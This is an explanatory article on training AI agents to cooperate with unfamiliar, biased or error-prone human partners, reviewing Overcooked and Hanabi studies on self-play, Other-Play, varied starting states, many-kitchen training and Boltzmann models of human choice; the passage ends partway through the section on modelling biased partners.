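# Training AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar people who are biased or make mistakes

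## The problem of cooperating with a person the agent has never met

An AI agent that works with a person has to adapt its actions to that person's. Engineers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task many times and a learning algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. A two-player task needs a partner throughout training. People cannot play hundreds of thousands of games, so the partner is normally another program, and the agent first plays with a person only after training. People have their own habits and preferences, make mistakes, and react more slowly than software. Agents that score very well with their training partners often do badly with people. Since 2019, much of the research on this problem has used Overcooked, a small cooking game for two players.

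One kitchen in that game, Distant Tomato, is a simple example of the problem. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed it for *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Players can make a soup of three onions or a soup of three tomatoes, each worth 20 points. The tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that the extra walking takes longer than the cooking time saved, so a pair that wants points should cook onions. Suppose the agent's partner dislikes onions and keeps fetching tomatoes. She puts one in the pot and goes back for another. Meanwhile, the agent adds an onion. A mixed soup is worth nothing, and neither of them can fix it by adding more ingredients.

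Yu and colleagues trained the agent with Fictitious Co-Play, a 2021 method in which an agent practises with many simulated cooks of different skill levels. All of those cooks had settled on onion soup because it scores best, so the agent had never practised with a partner for whom an onion was the wrong ingredient. With a scripted partner who only puts tomatoes in the pot, it averaged fewer points per game than a single soup earns.

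### Overcooked and its kitchens

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the research version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen drawn as a grid. At every time step, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, pause, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the cook is facing. The cooks have no action for talking to each other.

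To make a soup, the players carry three onions, one at a time, from a dispenser to the pot. The soup cooks for 20 time steps. A player then fetches a dish, fills it at the pot and carries it to the serving area, and both players receive 20 points regardless of who did the work. Carroll and colleagues score a game over 400 time steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. Both players can always see the whole kitchen.

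What makes the game hard depends on the kitchen's layout. Carroll and colleagues designed the first five kitchens below, and Yu and colleagues added the last two.

| Layout | Soups on order | What the two cooks have to manage |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Onion | One small shared space, in which they easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Onion | A division of labour: one cook is better placed to fill pots, the other to deliver |
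| Coordination Ring | Onion | Travel between two opposite corners without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Onion | Mutual dependence: neither can serve a soup alone, though they cannot collide |
| Counter Circuit | Onion | A shortcut that is easy to miss: passing onions across the middle counter instead of carrying them round |
| Distant Tomato | Onion, or tomato | Agreement during play on which soup to cook |
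| Many Orders | Onion, tomato, or one onion with two tomatoes | Three pots to keep busy, including a middle one that is easy to neglect |

The five original kitchens, including Coordination Ring, stock only onions, so a cook there cannot act on a preference for tomatoes. A cook can still have a fixed habit, and Yu and colleagues scripted partners in Coordination Ring who cover the counters with dishes. Results with those partners are weak evidence about how an agent would cooperate with someone who prefers tomatoes in another kitchen. The original kitchens are still the common testing ground. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests agents with people in all five and counts collisions per delivered soup as a measure of failed coordination.

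### The game in formal terms

A two-player cooperative game has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ open to each player, a rule $P$ that gives the next state once both have acted, and a reward function $R$ that pays both players the same. In Overcooked a state records where the cooks stand, what lies on the counters and in the pots, which orders are open and the time. A policy, written $\pi$, gives a player's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. When an agent with policy $\pi_A$ plays with a human who follows $\pi_H$, their expected return is

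$$J(\pi_A,\pi_H)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R\big(s_t,a_t^{(A)},a_t^{(H)}\big)\right].$$

The sum adds up the rewards of a game, and the expectation averages over any randomness in it. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 (Yu and colleagues use 0.99), so a soup counts for a little more now than later.

The agent will meet some person, and nobody can say in advance which. Yu and colleagues therefore write $P_H$ for the distribution of policies among the people whom the agent might meet, and state the aim as

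$$\pi_A^*=\arg\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H\sim P_H}\big[J(\pi_A,\pi_H)\big].$$

The goal is to choose the policy that earns the most reward on average over all those people. But $P_H$ is unknown, so every training method has to substitute something for it.

Self-play trains the agent with a copy of itself, or with one partner that learns alongside it, and maximises $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ over both policies at once. Many pairs of policies may reach the same top score. For example, a pair that always circles the ring clockwise does as well as one that always circles it anticlockwise, and each training run settles on one such convention more or less by accident. Cross-play reveals these conventions by pairing one player from one training run with the second player from another and comparing their score with what each scored with its own training partner.

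A best response is the policy that earns the most with a given partner or mix of partners. In Distant Tomato, the best response to an onion cook is to bring onions, but bringing onions to a cook who uses only tomatoes is about the worst thing an agent can do. Methods such as Fictitious Co-Play train an agent toward a best response to a partner pool, a set of simulated partners drawn at random during training. The pool stands in for $P_H$, so how well it represents $P_H$ limits how well training can prepare the agent.

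A little algebra makes the dependence plain. Suppose that a share $p$ of people cook only tomatoes and the rest only onions. An agent that always brings onions earns $J_{on}$ with the onion cooks and $J_{spoil}$ with the tomato cooks. A more watchful agent first finds out what its partner is cooking, which costs it $c$ points with the onion cooks, and then earns $J_{tom}$ with the tomato cooks. Watching pays on average when

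$$p\,(J_{tom}-J_{spoil}) > (1-p)\,c.$$

If every partner in the training pool cooks onions, then $p=0$ during training and the agent gains nothing by watching its partner, however much it would lose with a partner who cooks tomatoes. More training with the same pool will not help, because the agent has already solved the problem its designers set, and they set it with the wrong $p$.

An agent that watches its partner also needs memory. It can infer the partner's plan from two tomatoes in a pot, but when the kitchen is empty, it has only the partner's earlier moves to go by. Yu and colleagues therefore let the adaptive agent, the one that finally meets people, base its actions on the history of the game so far. They model the human as following a fixed policy. Carroll and colleagues make the same simplification, and note that real people learn their partner's habits as they play.

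$R$ in the formula is the task's score, and it does not measure whether the tomato-lover got her tomato soup or found the agent a nuisance. Yu and colleagues treat the judgement of human participants as the more fundamental measure because a person with a strong preference may keep the score low whatever the agent does, so the score alone understates the difference between a helpful partner and an unhelpful one.

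### Four ways in which people depart from what the agent expects

A person may follow a different convention from the one the agent learned. In Coordination Ring, for example, an agent trained to circle clockwise may meet a person going counterclockwise, and the two block each other until one gives way. Neither is playing badly, because either direction would have earned a full score if both had taken it.

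A person may have a goal other than scoring points, as the tomato cook does. Her play departs from the highest-scoring play in a consistent direction, which makes her a biased partner. A suboptimal partner is anyone who scores less than the best play would, for whatever reason, so she is suboptimal too. The term describes only her score on the task, and she may still pursue her own goal well. One way to model such a person is to give her a hidden reward function, a scoring rule that the agent cannot see.

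Carroll and colleagues describe a person making a mistake in Asymmetric Advantages. One soup is ready, and a second pot still lacks an onion. The person is well placed to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the person heads for a dish. An agent that expects perfect play predicts that she will turn around to get the onion, so it keeps heading for a dish too, and no one fills the pot. If her finger slipped, the error is random, and the agent can learn only how often to expect such errors. If she goes for the nearest dish every time a soup is ready, the error is systematic, and an attentive partner could plan around it after seeing it about twice.

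Finally, people have limited skill, perception and reaction time. Yu and colleagues recruited volunteers, more than nine in ten of whom had never played Overcooked. In earlier trials, people felt uncomfortable and could contribute little to the score when the agent moved much faster than they did, so the researchers inserted seven idle steps before each of the agent's moves. Although the screen shows everything, a person who is busy at one pot may not notice that the other has finished. Partners can also lack a skill entirely. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), which uses a version of the game with chopping, includes partners who cannot cut or deliver, and others who cannot handle plates and so will never bring one, however long the agent waits.

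These differences can be hard to tell apart from what a person does. Suppose a person in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the middle counter and walks off. She may be passing it to the agent, in which case the agent should pick it up and put it in the pot. She may like to line up onions, as one of Yu and colleagues' scripted partners does. She may have pressed the wrong key, or have meant to carry the onion round and seen too late that the pot was full. The agent can't tell which from a single onion, and its best next move is different if she is going to put down fifty more. Much of the disagreement over how to train agents for human partners is about which of these explanations the partner pool should represent, and in what proportion.

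### Two meanings of "zero-shot coordination"

Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner the agent has never met. Researchers use the term for two problems that differ in who the partner is.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied a narrower problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Several designers build agents separately and cannot agree on a strategy beforehand. The problem is to find a learning rule that, if all the designers adopt it, lets their agents coordinate the first time they meet. A practical example is cars from different manufacturers sharing a road. In a simpler example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score points only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained together through self-play will settle on one of the nine, because training lets them agree on which. Strangers cannot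 tell the nine apart, so if they choose among them, they match with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 on average. They should both pull the tenth lever and score 0.9, because it is the only one they can distinguish from the rest.

This works only if the stranger reasons in the same way. Hu and colleagues assume that the partner is also an agent designed to play with strangers, and that the two share no cues from outside the game. But people bring many such cues. A person might pull the leftmost lever, or the one at the height of her hand, and there is no particular reason to expect an agent designed for a like-minded partner to do well with her.

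*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines zero-shot coordination more broadly, as coordination with any new partner, including people, and this is the sense that matters for the tomato cook. In practice, the broader and narrower problems overlap. Hu and colleagues name humans as an example of a novel partner and report a preliminary test with some. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) runs cross-play in the five original kitchens, then pairs its agents with human proxies (models trained to imitate recorded human play), and then with people in two of the kitchens.

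*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) defends cross-play as an easier substitute for human trials, because agents from separate runs of one method that cannot work together are unlikely to work with anybody else. That argument is sound, but success in cross-play does not show that the agents will work with people. In the Distant Tomato layout, for example, agents that all cook onions would presumably work well together, but any of them would spoil the soup of a person cooking tomatoes.

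Ad hoc teamwork is the older name for the broader problem. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed it as a challenge to the field, with pick-up soccer among strangers as a model. The paper also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents. An evaluator draws a team from a pool of possible teammates, checks that it can reach a minimum score, and removes one member at random. Each candidate fills the empty place in turn, and the evaluator adds up each candidate's scores over many draws. This averages over partners as in the formula above, but requires every teammate to be competent enough to belong to some team that reaches the minimum score.

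Researchers disagree about how closely the terms "ad hoc teamwork" and "zero-shot coordination" match. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) treats them as mostly synonymous and notes that the exact formulation of zero-shot coordination is still disputed. Hu and colleagues see a difference in timing, since an agent in ad hoc teamwork usually learns about its teammates during play, whereas their own setting, zero-shot coordination, fixes the policy beforehand. The most useful distinction for biased partners comes from *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022), which classes zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every player's behaviour arises from an identical reward. Ad hoc teammates must share a common objective, but they may also have aims of their own that do not conflict with the common task. A cook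 who wants her soups to be tomato soups fits that description, but one who covers every counter with onions and never fills a pot barely does.

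## Experiments on why agents trained only with themselves fail

Self-play and related methods have produced programs that can compete with expert players of Go and StarCraft, although the programs never played with people in training. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this worked because those games are competitive. If one player's loss is the other's gain, a program that plans for its opponent's best move gets at least the score it planned for when the opponent makes a mistake. In their small example, the program chooses a move that guarantees 3 points, the human replies badly, and the program gets 7. When both players share one score, planning for the other player's best move hurts both. In their cooperative example, the program aims for an outcome worth 8 points that depends on the human's best move, but she makes a different one and both get 1, the lowest possible score.

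The researchers tested this idea in Overcooked with artificial partners and then with people. Their self-play agents did fail with other partners, but the results of later experiments support conflicting explanations.

### Training with a copy, and training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues first recorded pairs of people playing the five original kitchens. They dropped incomplete games and games that scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone, so the weakest play did not influence the later experiments. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long.

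The researchers split the recordings in half and trained a human proxy on each half by behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict the recorded person's next action from a description of the situation, including where the other cook and the nearest onion are. The proxies sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made any proxy that had stayed in one place for three steps take a random action. When paired with copies of themselves, most proxies scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but well below that in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. One proxy served as a training partner and the other only as a test partner.

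| Agent | Partner in training | Score with the test proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | A copy of itself | Low: it struggles to match the imitator |
| Population-based training | Two other learning agents; an altered copy of the best regularly replaces the worst | Low, as with self-play |
| Imitator | None: this is the training proxy, playing as the agent | Usually between self-play and human-aware |
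| Human-aware | The training proxy | Clearly above self-play |
| Gold standard | The test proxy itself | Highest |

The self-play and population-based agents scored excellently with their own kind and drastically worse with the test proxy. Part of that fall has nothing to do with the agent, because a partner who wastes steps limits what any pair can earn. The gold standard makes it possible to separate the two parts. Write $\pi_S$ for the self-play policy, $\pi_H$ for the test proxy and $\pi_B$ for the gold standard, which approximates the best response to that proxy. Then

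$$J(\pi_S,\pi_S)-J(\pi_S,\pi_H)=\big[J(\pi_S,\pi_S)-J(\pi_B,\pi_H)\big]+\big[J(\pi_B,\pi_H)-J(\pi_S,\pi_H)\big].$$

The left bracket is the loss that even a well-prepared agent suffers from playing with an imperfect partner, and the right bracket is the loss the self-play agent suffers from having prepared for a different partner. Carroll and colleagues found both losses, so the proxy's mistakes explain only part of the drop in performance.

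In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people use both. A self-play agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. The human-aware agent learned to use either pot, depending on the situation.

Agents that trained with a competent proxy from the start often learned to stand back and let the proxy earn the points. In four of the kitchens, the researchers therefore began training with self-play and gradually shifted to the proxy. They didn't need to do this in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone.

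### A planner that knows its partner

Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with planners, which compute their moves instead of learning them. They tested only two kitchens because the planning required so much computation. One planner works out the best joint plan for both cooks, takes the first step, observes what its partner did, and plans again. It scored higher with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did with theirs. Its score dropped sharply with the test proxy, largely because its plans assumed a partner who wastes no steps, and human play is much slower.

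A second kind of planner receives a model of its partner and plans around the moves the model predicts. When the model was the test proxy itself, the score was well above that of the planner that expected perfect play. When the model was the training proxy, a slightly different imitation of people, the advantage disappeared and the pair often got stuck repeating the same useless moves until the game ended. This could happen because the researchers had made every player deterministic to keep the computation manageable, so two players who returned to an earlier position could make the same moves again.

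An approximate model of people can still be useful. The human-aware agent gained a lot from training with the same imperfect proxy. The proxy's moves were partly random, so the agent had to learn to recover when a prediction was wrong. The planner had no such practice and no randomness to get it unstuck.

### The trial with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population-based or human-aware. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage across all kitchens was statistically significant (p = .01 against self-play and p < .01 against population-based training) but smaller than with the proxy.

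The main analysis leaves out 41 of roughly 300 games. In some of these, the person did nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, the person made no attempt to cook and got in the agent's way instead. The researchers guess that these participants, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to see what would make it fail. When the uncooperative games are included, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06). The trial is therefore weaker evidence about people who don't try to score.

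Carroll and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage with people partly to the fact that people, unlike the proxy, adapt to their partner. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent holding a soup always steps right and then down, even if somebody is standing in the way. People eventually learn this and keep clear. This learning helps the self-play agent most, since it has the most odd habits for people to learn. The quality of the proxy also mattered. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the proxy was a very poor model of people, and the agent trained with it did less well there.

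Yu and colleagues later checked how much of human play these proxies cover. In three of the kitchens, they measured the share of onions each player put in the pot and the share of soups each delivered. The proxies' games covered only part of the range found in the recorded human games. A good score with a proxy therefore does not show how well the agent would do with people who split the work in a way the proxy never does.

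### Conventions that a stranger cannot guess

Hu and colleagues explain the failure of self-play by conventions. Many choices in a game are arbitrary, in the sense that swapping their names would leave the game unchanged. Let $\phi$ be a relabelling of the states and actions, and let $a$ stand for the actions of both players. The relabelling is a symmetry of the game if

$$P(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),\phi(a))=P(s'\mid s,a)\quad\text{and}\quad R(\phi(s),\phi(a))=R(s,a),$$

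and if it also preserves what each player can see. Whatever convention a pair follows, the relabelled pair follows its mirror image and earns exactly the same, so self-play has no reason to prefer either.

Their remedy, Other-Play, changes what the agent maximises. Instead of $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

the average score with a partner whose labels have been shuffled at random. In practice, the training program gives each player its own relabelled version of the game at the start of every episode. The players still share one policy, but a habit that depends on a particular label now fails in most training games, and the agent learns to do without it.

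Take the ten levers described earlier, nine worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. A relabelling can swap any of the nine but has to leave the odd one where it is. Suppose that each player pulls the odd lever with probability $q$ and otherwise pulls a favourite among the nine. After the shuffle, two favourites coincide one time in nine, so the expected score is

$$0.9\,q^2+\tfrac{1}{9}(1-q)^2.$$

This is 0.11 at $q=0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $q=1$. Hu and colleagues ran both methods 30 times. The self-play agents earned 1 point with their training partners and failed to coordinate with anyone else, while the Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

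The researchers then used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. The best possible score is 25. Other-Play shuffles the colours because doing so leaves the game unchanged. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired each agent with the others trained by the same method.

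| Hanabi agents | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The plain self-play agents failed with new partners because they relied on private conventions. One agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard their first card, but a new partner took the hint as an instruction to play their second. Other-Play removed most of this confusion while barely reducing self-play performance. Card prediction, an extra training task in which the agent guesses whether its own cards are playable, helped even more, although it doesn't involve symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it pushes agents to act on what they can infer about the cards. Arbitrary labels were therefore only one of several sources of private conventions.

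Twenty members of a board game club also played with two of the agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks. The self-play agent's low score with people was hard to predict from its cross-play score, an average of 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point.

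Other-Play can also leave conventions in place. One Hanabi agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that works however the colours are shuffled. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a clearer example. Two players choose between two levers, see each other's choice, and choose again, losing a point whenever their choices differ. If they match in the first round, both can repeat their lever or both can switch. Either plan is optimal under Other-Play, but a player who repeats and a player who switches will choose different levers and lose a point. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language models on repeated lever games and numbers the levers separately for each player, so that "pull lever 1" cannot serve as a convention.

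### States that the agent has never seen

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A human proxy behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so practice with it exposes the agent to a wider range of situations. That variety may have helped, rather than the proxy's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely because population-based training should also widen the range, and it had not helped. That argument is weak, since three agents that train together and replace one another with copies may all develop nearly the same habits. Their better argument was that the planner also did badly with the proxy, even though it can compute a move from any state.

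Gessler and colleagues revived the explanation in *OvercookedV2*. When they played with Carroll and colleagues' agents, they noticed that a few plates on the counters of Cramped Room were enough to stop the agents from making soup, although it was still possible to make it. For the rest of the game, the agents stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. They failed because they had no sensible response to the plates on the counters, not because they followed a different convention from their partner.

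They isolated this effect in a toy problem, the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. Bob sees one of $2N$ light bulbs come on and guesses the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. If Alice presses button $a$, bulb $2a$ lights for a cat and bulb $2a+1$ for a dog. An even bulb always means a cat, whichever button she presses, so the two don't need to agree on a convention. Yet in ten self-play runs, each Bob learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used, and he failed with other Alices. A Bob who had trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all of them.

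To find out how much of the failure in Overcooked has this cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents and changed only the starting positions of their training games. Before each round of training, all the agents play one another, and the program saves every tenth state. Each agent then trains in self-play, starting each game from a random saved state. After ten rounds, it has seen many situations that strangers create without training with a stranger.

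| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Drop | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts | Drop, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

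(The drops come from unrounded scores.) The varied starts removed 53 of the 61 lost points in Forced Coordination, 60 of 104 in Counter Circuit, and 47 of 118 in Coordination Ring. The Coordination Ring figure understates the improvement, because cross-play scores there more than doubled. The drop stayed large partly because some agents also found a faster way to cook with their own copies, which raised the score from which the drop is measured.

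Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar states. The evidence is good for cross-play in these kitchens, with two reservations. First, the saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners, so training covered the kinds of states that the test would produce. A person who lines up plates along the counter would create different ones. Second, a partner's different convention can itself cause unfamiliar states. An agent that has only ever circled the ring clockwise fails when a partner who follows the opposite convention comes the other way. If some of its training games start in the middle of an anticlockwise round, the agent can learn to continue in that direction. Varied starts may thus teach it to recognise and follow conventions other than its own.

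Varied starts help much less when one cook knows something that the other has to find out. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens to test this, in which the cooks see only their surroundings and a wrong dish loses 20 points. In the simplest kitchen, one cook can see which recipe is on order and the other prepares it. Pressing a button reveals the recipe to both but carries a small penalty. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by inventing signals, such as placing an ingredient on a certain counter. They scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers. Varied starts raised the score with strangers only to −17, and Other-Play raised it to 4.

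Varied starts did help in a kitchen where the informed cook can show the recipe by beginning to cook it. They raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, compared with a self-play score of about 170. Even an unfamiliar partner can learn something about the recipe from an ingredient in the pot. Varied starts don't help when the cook signals by placing an ingredient on the counter, because only agents that trained together know what that signal means.

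### Training in many kitchens with one partner

Carroll and colleagues had suggested another way to test the unfamiliar-states explanation, which was to train a single agent in many different kitchens and see whether self-play then produces more general habits. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent still trains only with a copy of itself, but each game takes place in a new kitchen. A generator takes the walls of one of the five original layouts, scatters the pots, dispensers and serving areas along them, and sometimes rotates the whole kitchen 90 degrees. It can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. The researchers excluded the five original ones from training.

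A small game in the same paper suggests how training in new kitchens might prepare an agent for new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they occupy two different goal squares. A self-play pair that always starts from the same positions can adopt the rule "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the reverse. When the goals and starting positions change every time, no such fixed rule works, and each agent has to look at where the other is heading. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in an arrangement they had never played, compared with 0.955 for perfect adaptation.

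In Overcooked, the agents trained in many kitchens averaged 130.51 points in cross-play across the five original kitchens. Agents trained specifically for each of those kitchens scored lower, whether they were trained by ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, or E3T, a self-play method that makes one partner's moves partly random. In 100 other kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero.

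The zero result mostly reflects the change of kitchen, since an agent that has memorised where to walk cannot cook in a new room with any partner. The cross-play result is more direct evidence about partners, although scores could also be high if all the training runs happened to adopt the same convention. Jha and colleagues checked for this by pairing agents from different training methods, and their analysis of those games again favoured the many-kitchen agents.

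Jha and colleagues also ran a trial with 80 people, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. The many-kitchen agents scored higher with people than the Fictitious Co-Play agents did, but lower than the E3T agents, which had trained in the same kitchens used for the test. People still preferred the many-kitchen agents, which they found more adaptive and less frustrating. These agents also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues observed that they tend to get out of the way and go along with what the person is doing, which lowers the score if the person plays badly. An agent that pushes ahead with its own plan may score higher but be a worse partner, so ranking the agents by score alone would not have shown which ones people preferred.

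### Adding varied partners

Jha and colleagues also tried varying the kitchens and the partners together, by adding E3T's partly random partner to many-kitchen training. The cross-play average in the five original kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. They suspect that so much variety at once needs a larger network and longer training.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports a version that works. The researchers first train several agents by self-play in many kitchens and save copies of each from early, middle and late in training. The final agent then trains with these copies as partners, again in many kitchens. It also has to predict the next state of the game, and doing this well requires some grasp of the partner, whose actions affect that state. Without the prediction task, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

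A foraging game in the same paper shows why it is worth training with varied partners. Two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained with a copy of themselves in many environments did well when the goals moved to new places. When their partners were new too, they earned about half as much as the agent trained with the pool. So training in many environments does not always remove conventions. Members of the Overcooked pool also had different conventions, although all of them had trained in thousands of other kitchens. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

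The agent trained with the pool outscored the many-kitchen agents, and several methods that train in one kitchen, in cross-play in the five original kitchens. It also outscored them with human proxies in those kitchens, and with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The test with people did not include E3T, the highest scorer in Jha and colleagues' trial, so it remains open which of the two would score higher with people. By the researchers' own measure, the pool's members differed from one another slightly less, on average, than those of the three other pools they examined. The prediction task and the many kitchens may therefore account for more of the gain than the partners themselves.

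This agent has learned to tell from a partner's play how much help to expect, which matters when the partner is suboptimal. It does this without a programmed model of human bias. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent is holding an onion, and the nearer pot contains one onion while the farther pot contains two. With a well-trained partner, it uses the nearer pot and leaves the rest to the partner, but with a barely trained one it tends to walk to the fuller pot and complete that soup itself.

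### The part that a different goal would add

With artificial partners that try to score, the causes of failure differ roughly by kitchen. Unfamiliar states explain nearly all of the failure in Forced Coordination and more than half of it in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, their effect is hard to separate from that of the choice of direction. Private conventions cause most of the failure in Hanabi and in the kitchens where one cook has to signal a hidden recipe.

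These proportions do not apply to people. Cross-play partners are quick and competent, so cross-play cannot measure how much an agent loses by overestimating its partner. Carroll and colleagues' test of a planner isolates that loss. No state was unfamiliar to the planner, but it still did badly with a human proxy that moved more slowly than it had assumed.

None of these partners has a goal of their own, unlike the woman in Distant Tomato, who wants only tomato soup. Other-Play would not help an agent work with her. Swapping onions and tomatoes is not a symmetry of that kitchen, because tomatoes are farther away and their soup cooks faster, so the relabelled partner would still cook onions.

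Varied starting states would help a little. If all the agents cook onions, the saved states contain no tomatoes, but the designers could add states in which the pot already holds two tomatoes. Completing that soup earns the agent and its copy 20 points, so they would learn to add a third tomato, and the agent would then complete her first soup correctly. But in training, once the soup is served and the pot is empty, the copy goes back to onions. The agent learns to do the same, so it would spoil her second soup.

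An agent that practices in many kitchens could learn to cook tomatoes wherever they are close to the pot. It would still choose the soup to suit the kitchen, because its training partner always cooks whatever scores best there. A pool of partners with different skill levels has the same limitation, since all of them learned from the task's score. The share $p$ of tomato cooks in the earlier inequality is therefore still zero under all these training schemes. It rises only if some training partners cook tomatoes even where another soup scores higher.

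## Theory: how a biased partner can be represented

To include biased partners in the training pool, a designer needs a mathematical model of a person who deviates from the best play. The most common model treats every deviation as a random error, so it poorly fits someone who deviates in the same direction every time. Other models treat the deviation as a habit, a misjudged risk, or the pursuit of a private reward.

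### Errors as random noise

Boltzmann rationality is the standard model of noisy choice. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward a person can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$. The model gives that action the probability

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}.$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how noisy her choices are. At $\beta=0$ she chooses completely at random, and as $\beta$ grows she takes the best action almost every time. In between, she makes mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

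Suppose fetching an onion is worth 10, fetching a tomato is worth 8, and $\beta=1$. A cook then fetches the onion with probability $e^{10}/(e^{10}+e^{8})$, about 88%, and the tomato with probability 12%. If each choice is independent, the chance of ten tomatoes in a row is about 6 in ten billion, so a designer who draws training partners from this model will almost never see a cook who consistently fetches tomatoes. Adding noise by lowering $\beta$ barely helps, because even at $\beta=0$ the chance is only 1 in 1,024, and a cook with that setting makes all her other moves at random too.

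Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out a second problem. They write the model for a whole trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in a game:

$$p(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Under this formula, the probability of the next action depends only on the current state, so a partner's past actions don't help predict future ones. After ten tomatoes in a row, the chance of an eleventh is still 12%. An agent that trains with such partners has no reason to watch what they do.

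*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$, so that a person can be careful in some situations and careless in others. This is a more realistic model of where people make mistakes. But wherever $\beta(s)$ is not negative, the better action is still at least as likely as the worse one, and the person's earlier choices still don't help to predict the next.

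### Errors as habits

Laidlaw and Dragan's own model applies the exponential rule to whole policies instead of trajectories. The Boltzmann policy distribution is

$$p(\pi)\propto\exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. In effect, the person draws one policy at the start and keeps it. Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate this with a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but she has taken route A four days running. Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B for the fifth day. The new model predicts route A, because it weights each policy by how well it fits what she has done so far:

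$$P(a_t\mid\text{history})=\int \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(\pi\mid\text{history})\,d\pi.$$

In the onion and tomato example, suppose a cook can have only two policies, always onion (worth 10) or always tomato (worth 8). The odds of 88 to 12 now apply once, to the choice of policy. The chance of ten tomatoes in a row is therefore 12%, and after the first tomato the rest are certain.

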